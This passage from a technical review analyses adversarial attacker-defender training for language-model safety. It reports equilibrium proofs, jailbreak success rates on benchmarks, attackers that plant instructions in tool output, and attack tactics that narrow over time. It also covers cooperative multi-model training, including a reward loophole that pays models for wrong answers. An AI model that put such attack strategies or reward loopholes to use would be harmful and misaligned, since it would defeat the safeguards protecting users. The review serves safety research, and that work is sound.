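The table also suggests why a proposer without a memory would repeat itself. After five rounds, the solver's accuracy on the first round's questions had risen only from 47.5% to 60.5%. If agreement among its answers rose by a similar amount, a reward that peaks at 50% would have fallen only from about 0.48 to 0.40. The old questions would still have earned most of their original reward, so the target moved too slowly to push the proposer toward new ones.

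It is unclear why the later solvers in *R-Zero* got worse. A similar table would show whether they had forgotten particular kinds of question, as in a cycle, or had become worse at everything, which would suggest that repetitive questions and bad labels were the cause.

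## Do attackers and defenders trained together reach an equilibrium?

Each round of Liu and colleagues' safety-training game starts with a harmful or harmless seed request. The attacker rewrites the request, the defender answers the rewritten version, and a fixed judge model checks the answer. The defender earns reward for avoiding harm, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite, so it can also win by getting the defender to refuse something harmless. Without that rule, the defender could do well by refusing everything.

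### Safety at equilibrium

Their theorem, that a defender at Nash equilibrium is safe on every prompt, applies to a simplified game. An unsafe answer earns the defender −1, a safe answer earns between 0 and 1, and the attacker earns the negative of either. The proof is by contradiction:

- Suppose the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker that sent only this prompt would hold the defender to −1. The attacker can't gain by switching at equilibrium, so the defender must already be earning −1.
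- A defender that refused everything would earn at least 0. The defender could therefore gain by switching, which is impossible at equilibrium.

The proof assumes that a safe answer worth at least 0 always exists, that the judge is right about what is safe, and that both players are exactly at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that training will bring the players to equilibrium.

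Their practical game also penalises refusing harmless requests. They account for this by allowing only defenders that do not refuse such requests, but this excludes the always-refusing defender used in the proof. The proof then requires the stronger assumption that some defender can tell harmful requests from harmless ones and answer the harmless ones safely.

The proof also assumes that the defender gives a fixed answer to each prompt, but language models usually sample their answers. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that, with sampling, a Nash equilibrium guarantees safety only on average. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt whose best answer earns 0.2. On another prompt, the defender might give an unsafe answer, worth −1, 40% of the time and a perfect answer, worth 1, the other 60%. That also averages 0.2, so the attacker has no reason to switch to this prompt,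 and the defender loses nothing by its unsafe answers because the prompt is never sent.

Wen and colleagues close this gap with a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Any answer it might give then earns at least as much as a refusal, so all its answers are safe. The proof doesn't depend on the attacker's reward. It shows that such a defender is safe, but not how to train one.

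### Which side has the moving target?

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, observe that the defender's best answer to a prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends it. If each policy is a table of probabilities and each player has a KL penalty, the defender has one best policy, the attacker has one best response to it, and together these form the only equilibrium. Only the model that moves first, here the attacker, has a moving reward target, as with the Leader and Follower that Formenti and colleagues trained, so the game itself does not make the pair cycle.

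Because of the KL penalty, unsafe answers never quite disappear. If the original model answers some prompt unsafely half the time, and a safe answer earns 1 more point of reward than an unsafe one, a KL coefficient of 0.1 still leaves about one unsafe answer in 22,000.

The defender's target can still move if a prompt is ambiguous. In the game that Paulus and colleagues use, the correct behaviour depends on the seed request, which the defender can't see. If the same prompt could come from a harmful or a harmless seed, the best answer depends on how often each occurs, which the attacker influences.

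A more serious problem is that training a network on one kind of attack, unlike updating one entry in a table, changes its answers to others. Suppose a defender can resist attack A with probability p only if it resists attack B with probability 1 − p, and the attacker picks whichever attack the defender resists less. A defender trained only on the latest attacks will then switch between resisting A and resisting B, as in matching pennies. It cycles because it forgets how to resist the earlier attack, so a network that could learn to resist both would escape the cycle. *COPA* (2026) treats defence as learning to resist a sequence of attacks without forgetting the earlier ones, and replays old examples during training.

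### Does it help to train both sides?

Liu and colleagues compared joint training with training only the defender on a fixed set of prompts. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The first three numeric columns give the attack success rates on three safety benchmarks. Some versions were also trained on the original model's answers to ordinary requests, to preserve conversational quality.

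| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 9.4% | 51.4% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Both roles | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with ordinary answers | 12.2% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Both roles, with ordinary answers | 8.0% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

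Joint training usually lowered attack success, though it also led to a few more refusals of harmless requests. But an attacker also supplies more varied prompts than a fixed dataset, which could explain the lower attack success, so this comparison does not show that the attacker has to keep learning.

Two other teams tested that directly by freezing the attacker, and their results disagree. Both used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the defender. Paulus and colleagues found that letting the attacker learn cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 16.6% to 8.5%. Wen and colleagues found that it raised attack success from 12.7% to 19.8%, although the defender also answered more harmless requests (96.8%, up from 91.6%). The frozen attacker in the first study had learned only to write in the right format, while the one in the second had already been trained to attack, so there was less to gain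 from training it further.

In the system that Paulus and colleagues built, the attacker and defender both generate their training texts from a running average of their recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes. Slowing the target down in this way mattered more than training the attacker. Without the averaging, attack success on WildJailbreak was 49.5%.

An attacker trained against a frozen defender tends to rely on few tactics. When Liu and colleagues froze the defender, 86% of the attacks used a single tactic. With joint training, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

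### Healthy alternation or a cycle?

Wallace and colleagues describe their attacker's rising and falling success rate as healthy, but a defender that kept forgetting and relearning defences could produce the same pattern.

In such a cycle, the defender would periodically get worse against old attackers and against attacks from outside the training run. Wallace and colleagues found that robustness on held-out tests rose almost steadily, which makes large drops of this kind unlikely. Robustness also rose faster and ended higher than when they trained the defender against either of two frozen attackers, one of which could query the defender and refine its attacks.

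Their checkpoint tests showed that the attacker kept improving, but are less informative about the defender. An old weakness could still have returned, in which case an early attacker would do better against a late defender than against one from the middle of the run.

Attack success can also move mostly in one direction. In *CoDeL* (2026), it fell from 29% to 3% over ten rounds when both sides trained, and rose from 27% to 66% when the defender was frozen. Both sides also trained in Tava's *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), but across three runs, the median success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% in the first three attacker updates to 40% in the last three. The attacker got up to 128 optimiser steps per round and the defender only about 12, so the defender may have adapted too slowly to keep up.

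The attacks in those runs also became more alike. By the end, the average distance between attacks on the same request was 61–63% of its starting value. In one run it dropped to 66%, rose to 83% and then fell again, so measuring it at a single checkpoint could mislead.

In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava compared a defender in training with a frozen one.

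| Attacker updates | Diversity retained, defender training | Diversity retained, defender frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 89% | 50% |
| 24 | 55% | 52% |

Training the defender seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it. Each setup was run only once, and the two runs already differed before the first defender update, so the size of the delay is uncertain. The greater variety that Liu and colleagues found under joint training might also have faded in a longer run.

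The follow-up also gives some evidence against a cycle. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked about 13 percentage points more often than other attacks. This advantage did not shrink right after each defender update, as it should have if the update had closed off the strategies that worked before. By the end of the run, more than 80% of the attacks opened with the same four words, so the attacker had largely settled on one approach.

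### Populations of opponents

Training against a population of opponents can stop a cycle caused by forgetting. In the example with attacks A and B, a defender that always faces an equal mix of past attackers gains nothing by guarding against one attack more than the other. If its losses grow more steeply as its resistance to either attack falls, it will settle at p = 0.5. The defender is then stable but still unsafe, because each attack succeeds half the time. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) likewise argues for training a game-playing agent against a varied population because strategies in such games can beat one another in a cycle.

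In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender, each against a mixture of current and past opponents. The defender was a 9-billion-parameter model that used software tools, and the attacker planted instructions in the text the tools returned. Attack success fell from 41.3% before training to 25.8%, compared with 28.1% for joint training without past opponents. In a separate comparison, the defender completed its task safely 54.1% of the time when both sides met past opponents, 52.2% when only the defender did, 52.7% when only the attacker did, and 51.7% when neither did. These gains are small, and each version was trained only once.

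Wallace and colleagues trained their attacker against many defenders at once, mainly to keep its attacks varied. With only one defender, it often settled on a narrow class of strategies. They included some defenders that were highly robust to different kinds of attack, so that the attacker had to look for each one's weaknesses. In a demonstration with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked against one did not always work against the other eight. This shows that the attacker adapted to its opponents, but because they were frozen, it does not show that using a population of defenders makes joint training more stable.

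### Has any run reached equilibrium?

Some teams interpret a levelling-off in results as equilibrium. Wen and colleagues played saved attackers against saved defenders on 320 harmful requests and concluded that the game had gradually stabilised. *CHASE* (2026) reports average harm scores of 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115 over three rounds, and interprets the shrinking improvements as convergence. But improvements also shrink when an attacker stops finding new attacks, and three rounds could cover only the falling part of a longer cycle.

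Tests with attackers from outside the training run cast doubt on whether the defender reaches an equilibrium. By the end of training in Liu and colleagues' system, nearly all of the defender's answers were harmless. Yet an outside attacker that sends single prompts still succeeded 10.8% of the time against their 14-billion-parameter model, down from 21.8% before training. The attacker in the game could have sent the same prompts, so unless the judges disagree about what counts as harmful, the defender had not reached the equilibrium in the theorem. Attacks spread over several turns, which the single-turn game does not include, worked far more often. One such system succeeded on 85.4% of harmful requests against the defender that Wen and colleagues trained, down from 94.9% before training.

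Zhang and colleagues ran the stricter test of freezing the defender and training an attacker against it. They had first fine-tuned their jointly trained defender on examples of larger models completing tasks safely while under attack, which cut attack success from 25.8% to 0.2%. When the attacker trained further against this frozen defender, its success rate peaked at only 0.59%. However, the attacker received almost no reward unless an attack worked, so it had very little to learn from, and a stronger attacker might have found more successful attacks.

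They also checked whether old weaknesses had returned. Four attackers saved from earlier in training each attempted 1,187 tasks twice, and at least one of the eight attempts succeeded on 5.0% of the tasks. Most of the old attacks no longer worked, but a single attempt per task would have missed nearly all the remaining weaknesses.

Joint training alone did not make the defender this robust. When Zhang and colleagues continued it without the examples, six attackers still succeeded 15% to 31% of the time. But joint training did provide a better starting point for fine-tuning. Attacks succeeded 0.25% of the time against the jointly trained model after fine-tuning, compared with 6.0% against the original model after the same fine-tuning.

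## Does a shared reward remove the problem for teams of models?

When several models earn the same reward, none can gain at another's expense, so there is no conflict between them to make their training cycle. The reward target still moves, because each model's most useful answer depends on what its teammates do, but the theoretical guarantees are much better in this case.

Those guarantees cover a wider class called potential games. In a potential game, a single function Φ of everyone's policies tracks all the players' incentives: whenever one player alone changes its policy, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's reward. With a shared reward, Φ is the reward itself. Rivals can have a potential too. For the two firms that each earned their own quantity times (12 − q₁ − q₂), it is

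Φ = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂

If players take turns, and each changes its choice only when it gains, every change raises Φ. The players can therefore never return to an earlier combination of choices. If there are finitely many combinations, they must eventually stop, and they can stop only at a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose two models each write half of a program, and the halves work together only if both use the same data format. Each cell gives the shared reward.

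| | Second model uses A | Second model uses B |
|---|---|---|
| First model uses A | 2 | 0 |
| First model uses B | 0 | 1 |

If the first model starts with format A and the second with format B, switching either one alone ends the mismatch. But if both update at once, each adopts the format the other has just dropped. They can keep swapping forever and get no reward, even though both are trained on the same reward function.

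Taking turns can also leave the models stuck with a lower reward. If the first model is the one to switch, both end up using B and earn 1 instead of 2. Neither will then leave B, because a model that switched alone would earn 0.

Adjusting the models' probabilities of using A in small simultaneous steps avoids the endless swapping, since both models follow the slope of the same reward, but they can still reach the worse equilibrium. They settle on B whenever their starting probabilities of using A add up to less than two-thirds. Because earlier training shapes those probabilities, it can determine which equilibrium the team reaches.

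Larger teams can overcorrect more. Suppose three models write parts of a report that should total 900 words, and the draft has 990. If each cuts 90 words, the total falls to 720. If each then adds 180, it rises to 1,260. Two models would swing between 990 and 810, while three get further from the target each time. The three would settle if they took turns, or if each made less than two-thirds of the full correction. The drivers in an earlier section, whose route choices became chaotic, were also playing a potential game, so learners in a potential game can still fail to settle when they take large steps together.

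### When the environment responds to the team

Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, study games in which players make a series of choices, and the rewards and transitions depend on the policies the players deploy. AI assistants, for example, may gradually change what their users want. Each set of deployed policies produces a game with a potential, but different policies can produce different games.

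Sahitaj and colleagues prove that, as with a single learner, a performatively stable equilibrium always exists if the environment's response has no jumps, no matter how strong the response is. This condition excludes environments like the survival chain.

They also bound how much a player could still gain by switching once the environment's response counts. The bound is

(1/(1 − δ)) × ( ωᵣ + δ × ωₚ × √S / (1 − δ) )

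where δ is the discount factor, S is the number of states, and ωᵣ and ωₚ are the sensitivities of the rewards and transitions. With δ = 0.9, 100 states and both sensitivities at 0.001, the bound is 0.91, when the highest possible value is 10. It vanishes if the environment stops responding, but it grows with the number of states, so it is of little use for text.

Most of their convergence results are for the best iterate, meaning that at least one set of policies during the run was close to stable, but not necessarily the last. For plain gradient steps, even this guarantee holds only up to an error that comes from the environment's response and does not shrink with more rounds.

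Natural policy gradient, which multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its advantage, does better. Its best-iterate bound falls to zero as 1/√T over T rounds. If the rule's fixed points are isolated, its last iterate also converges to an exact stable equilibrium, but with no limit on how long this takes. The best-iterate bound depends on the lowest probability any player gives its best action, which could be tiny for a language model. Penalizing very low probabilities removes this dependence.

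The paper's simulations used two small games. Learning converged more slowly when the environment responded more strongly, and in one game, plain gradient learners kept moving around within a region of stable equilibria when the response was strongest. Natural gradient usually converged faster, although the penalised version sometimes settled where players had more to gain by switching strategies.

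### Can language models learn to coordinate?

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test much like the data-format game. One 3-billion-parameter model wrote a helper function while another wrote the main function of the same program, and neither saw the other's code. Both trained on one shared reward for producing valid code, passing tests and using the helper.

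On problems suited to this division of labour, training raised the pair's test pass rate from 40.1% to 71.2%. A single 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.4% before fine-tuning and 66.7% after. The pair had learned to anticipate each other's code, so a shared reward can train models to coordinate without communicating.

An earlier method, from *Coevolving with the Other You* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2024), trains two copies of a model on the sum of their rewards. One copy answers first, and the other reads that answer before writing its own. The copies regularly swap roles, because the second might otherwise come to depend on having an answer to read.

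Could a developer avoid the moving target by training one model and freezing its teammates? Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL2*, argue that this can prevent collaboration from developing. In their simplified game, a model can contribute an exploratory idea, which earns R₁ now, or work independently, which earns a higher reward, R₂. Enough exploratory contributions unlock a still higher reward, R₃, for everyone. If a partner collaborates with probability p, they find that a model should collaborate when

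(R₃ − R₂) × p ≥ R₂ − R₁

This condition fits a two-turn game in which both models must collaborate on the first turn. With invented rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 1, a model should collaborate only if its partner does so at least 40% of the time. A model trained with a frozen partner that collaborates 30% of the time learns to work alone and earns 1.0 over the two turns, although each could earn 1.3 if both collaborated.

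Training both models doesn't necessarily solve this. If both start at 30%, each earns more by collaborating less. Sharing the reward helps more. If each model earns the average of the two rewards, it bears only half the penalty for its own contribution, and the threshold falls from 40% to 20%. A pair starting at 30% would then learn to collaborate, but one starting at 10% still would not.

If one contribution is enough to unlock the higher reward, the incentive reverses. With individual rewards, a model should collaborate only if its partner collaborates at most 60% of the time, and otherwise leave the work to the partner.

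In longer versions of the game, Park and colleagues found that a model facing a fixed partner tended not to collaborate, even when the partner did so 50% to 70% of the time. Two jointly optimised models collaborated much more. However, the researchers calculated that joint solution directly, so the result shows that a collaborative equilibrium exists but doesn't show that training would find it.

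They also trained language models to discuss a question over three turns. Each model's reward combined a verifier's score for its own answer with the average score of all the models' later answers. Models trained on a language-inference task then discussed school maths problems, which they had not trained on.

| Accuracy on maths problems | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
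| Trained on the other task | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |

The trained models seem to have learned something general about using one another's answers. Fine-tuning models to imitate transcripts of the best discussions did not teach this and lowered accuracy by about 11 points. However, the main experiments do not include a language model trained with a frozen partner, so the evidence against training one model alone comes only from the simplified game.

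### Updating teammates in turn

Taking turns prevents cycles in a potential game if every update is a real improvement. With sampled conversations, an update may only appear to be one. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SAT*, short for Sequential Agent Tuning, give a lower bound on the change in the team's reward after each model has updated once:

change ≥ estimated gains − (2δ/(1 − δ)²) × A × (sum of √(cᵢ/2)) − estimation errors

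A is the largest possible advantage of any action, and cᵢ is a cap on the KL divergence between model i's new and old policies in any state. The estimates must also account for teammates that have already updated. The middle term is needed because each update changes which situations arise, but the estimates use the situations the team reached before that update.

Xie and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of monotonic improvement, but the right-hand side can be negative. They also show that one update can gain at most A√(2c)/(1 − δ). The penalty is δ/(1 − δ) times that maximum, whatever the cap, so making smaller updates does not help. The bound can guarantee an improvement only if δ is below one half. With δ = 0.9, the penalty is nine times the largest possible gain.

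A tighter bound on the penalty would fix this. The current penalty allows for an advantage as large as A in every new situation, but a policy that has moved by at most c has an average advantage of at most A√(2c) in any state. Using this limit reduces the penalty to 2δAc/(1 − δ)². With δ = 0.9, A = 1 and c = 0.0001, the penalty is 0.018 and the largest possible gain is 0.141. Small updates can then guarantee improvement if the estimates are accurate enough, as in classical results for a single policy.

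The experimental scores are hard to interpret because the paper's text and main table disagree. The text gives a team of three 4-billion-parameter models 70.3% on the AIME 2024 maths competition, while the table gives it 86.3%. In practice, improvement was also not strictly monotonic, and the paper reports a 2.7% violation rate in the first stage.

*SAT* reuses conversations from the start of each stage and reweights them to account for the updates since then. *TeamTR*, which has the same first author, collects new conversations after every update. Without new data or reweighting, the second model trains on data that are one update old, the third on data two updates old, and so on. The penalty in the bound then grows with n(n + 1)/2 for n models instead of with n, so for eight models it is 36 units instead of 8.

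The experiments in *TeamTR* support this. Eight small models reached 87.9% accuracy on a set of maths problems with new conversations and 58.7% with old ones. *TeamTR* also tested the two parts of its method separately on AIME 2024, using a team of three larger models.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New conversations after every update, with a cap on each update | 88.1% |
| New conversations after every second update | 79.3% |
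| Old conversations throughout the stage | 71.1% |
| New conversations, but no cap | 68.3% |

Generating new conversations after every update used only about 11% more tokens than reusing old ones. The cap mattered at least as much as using new conversations, which fits the report-length example, where large corrections caused the problem.

Teams also develop conventions. When the researchers replaced one trained model with a stronger one, the team's score on AIME 2024 at first fell by 18%. Training the new model to imitate the old one on 500 sample conversations before it joined the team largely prevented the drop.

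### Shaping rewards that change during training

A team's shared reward may itself change during training. Developers often add a shaping reward for intermediate progress. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite such a reward during training by turning an operator's instructions into weights on five features, such as covering all the targets or avoiding collisions. The learners were teams of small networks playing simple games, not language models.

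If h(s) is the weighted score of state s, the shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is δ × h(s′) − h(s). With fixed weights, the intermediate scores cancel over an episode, leaving only the starting state's score and a final-state term that developers can set to zero. The shaping therefore doesn't change the best policy.

The learners stored 5,000 past episodes and trained on random samples of them. Suppose a move improved coverage by one unit when the weight on coverage was 4, and the weight is now 1. Ignoring discounting, the move earns an extra reward of 4 in the stored episode but only 1 in a new one. Training on both teaches the network a blend of the two rewards, which matches neither the old instruction nor the current one.

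Keddouri and colleagues compared four versions, each with five random seeds. One got new weights before every episode, another kept the weights fixed within long phases, and a third moved them only 20% of the way to each newly suggested value.

| Success rate | No shaping | New weights every episode | Frozen in phases | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks | 74.4% | 15.2% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
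| Collecting food together | 0.1% | 95.0% | Over 94% | 95.9% |
| Small combat game | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

In the first game, constantly rewriting the shaping reward ruined the performance of a team that could already do the task, even though that reward was only about 5% as large as the main reward. In the second game, the team almost never succeeded without shaping, so even an inconsistent shaping reward helped.

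The weights changed only between episodes, so the shaping rewards still cancelled within each one. This makes stored experience a likely cause of the collapse, but the experiment did not isolate it. A direct test would store the five features and recalculate the reward each time the learner reused an episode.

The smoothing result may be fragile. In a preliminary test with one seed, the final success rate was 42% when the weights moved 10% of the way and 86% when they moved 20%. Freezing has a clearer justification because the usual guarantee holds within each phase.

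Language models that train only on fresh answers avoid the problem of outdated stored rewards. Pooling old data worked in iterated RLHF because the judge never changed, so old comparisons remained valid. If a reward model is retrained, the scores it gave earlier would no longer be valid.

### What individual rewards bring back

A model can learn little about its own contribution from a shared reward. If a team's eight models contribute equally and independently to the variation in its score, each accounts for only an eighth of the variance. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, also notes that a shared reward does not directly address free-riding.

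Dividing credit among agents may matter less than it seems. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one team reward without dividing the credit, and notes that simple learners using only that kind of reward have matched more elaborate methods on StarCraft benchmarks.

Many systems add individual rewards anyway. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) gives each model a multiple of the team reward plus a reward for its own role. If the role reward depends only on that model's output, a single-turn game still has a potential, which is the weighted team reward plus the sum of all the role rewards. The same reasoning covers each model's KL penalty, which depends only on that model's policy. In multi-turn training, teammates can change the situations in which a model earns its role reward, so this argument doesn't automatically apply.

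A potential doesn't guarantee that the role reward encourages useful work. In one example from *Stronger-MAS*, a model that writes tests earns its role reward when a correct reference program passes them, so trivial tests are enough. Only the team reward encourages tests that catch its teammate's errors.

Rewards that depend on teammates' answers are riskier. To encourage mistakes that help others, Park and colleagues tried giving a model a bonus of 2 for a wrong answer just before the majority changed from wrong to right. A right answer at that point earned no bonus. Since the verifier's score is at most 1, a model would earn more by being wrong whenever the majority was about to correct itself. The researchers report that this setting improved collaboration, so the models may not have learned to exploit the loophole.

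Another option is to reward each model with its Shapley value, which is the average of what it adds to the team over every order in which the models could join. According to the survey, the computation required grows combinatorially with team size. A model's contribution also depends on its teammates' abilities, so its reward still changes as they learn.

The way a trainer processes a shared reward can still cause instability. A common method scores each answer against the average reward of a group. *Dr. MAS* (2026) found that using one average for all the agents can produce spikes in the updates when the agents' typical rewards differ. If one agent usually earns 0.9 and another 0.1, the joint average is 0.5, so the first agent's answers can score well even when they fall below its own average. Scoring each agent against its own average made training more stable.

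### Agreement on the wrong thing

A shared reward removes conflict between the learners, but it can still measure the wrong thing. Liu, Liang and colleagues also trained two models to summarize the same post, one briefly and one at length. The shared reward measured the summaries' lengths, their overlap in vocabulary and their use of transition words. Training raised the reward from 23% to 94% of its maximum, but it did not measure whether the summaries were accurate.

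Even with a good reward, a team can settle into a worse equilibrium. The usual check, retraining one model while its teammates stay frozen, would not detect this in the pair that uses format B. To find the better format, a developer would have to change both models together or train several teams from different starting habits. If those teams settle at clearly different scores, at least one has stopped short of what the models could achieve together.
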